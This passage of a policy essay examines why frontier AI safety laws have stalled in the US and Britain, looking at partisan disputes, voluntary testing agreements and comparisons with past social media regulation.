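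Politicians in Washington worry more about China. This concern is a serious objection to an American pause but a much weaker one to the FRONTIER Act, whose strictest duties apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion developing AI in three years. An outside assessment would cost a tiny fraction of that. China also has binding rules for public AI services, although they are mainly meant to control the content those services produce.

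A crowded agenda is a better explanation for a late bill than for one that never arrives. House leaders set the short September calendar themselves, and still found time to pass a bill on data centers' energy costs.

Disagreement over the text has done more lasting harm. In Washington, preemption divides Democrats from Republicans and advocates from one another. In London, Labour first planned a short bill requiring companies to submit their models for testing. Ministers then decided to include copyright, which tied the bill to a dispute between AI companies and artists, one of the most bitter in British technology policy. The artists may be right, but a narrow safety bill could have passed without settling that dispute.

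Voluntary promises make these delays easier to accept. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading companies' models by agreement, so a minister can say testing is happening without a law. The agreements work as long as companies cooperate. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and no regulator had the power to decide who was right.

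The executive's position has probably mattered most in both countries. Trump preferred promises, British ministers preferred to wait, and popular demand could not force a vote in either country. Money may have influenced those preferences, but even if advocates had matched the companies' spending, they would still have had to change them.

### The precedent of social media

Americans have wanted more regulation of social media for years, but Congress has passed very little. In a 2023 Pew survey, 81% of adults supported requiring parental consent for minors to open social media accounts. The main federal law on children's privacy online still dates from 1998. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave Congress internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers, and in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg apologized to parents at a Senate hearing. That July the Senate passed a package on children's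 online safety by 91–3, but the House never voted on it.

Facebook ran advertisements calling for new internet regulations during this period. A company risks little by supporting regulation when no particular bill is about to pass, so OpenAI's support for parts of the FRONTIER Act will mean more if the company maintains it through amendments and a vote.

AI legislation may turn out differently. Several leading AI companies have asked for federal rules, and a duty to test for bioweapons raises fewer free-speech problems than a duty to control what teenagers read. Hacking by AI models is also easier to present as a national security threat.

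Britain's experience with social media was different too. Its Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, four and a half years after the government published its plans. On the same schedule, a frontier AI law promised in July 2024 would pass around January 2029. The delay so far is therefore poor evidence that Britain will never legislate, though AI could change a great deal by 2029.

National security concerns did help Congress pass one major social media law. In April 2024, as part of a foreign aid package, Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law the following January. Trump then took office and repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it while he arranged a sale.
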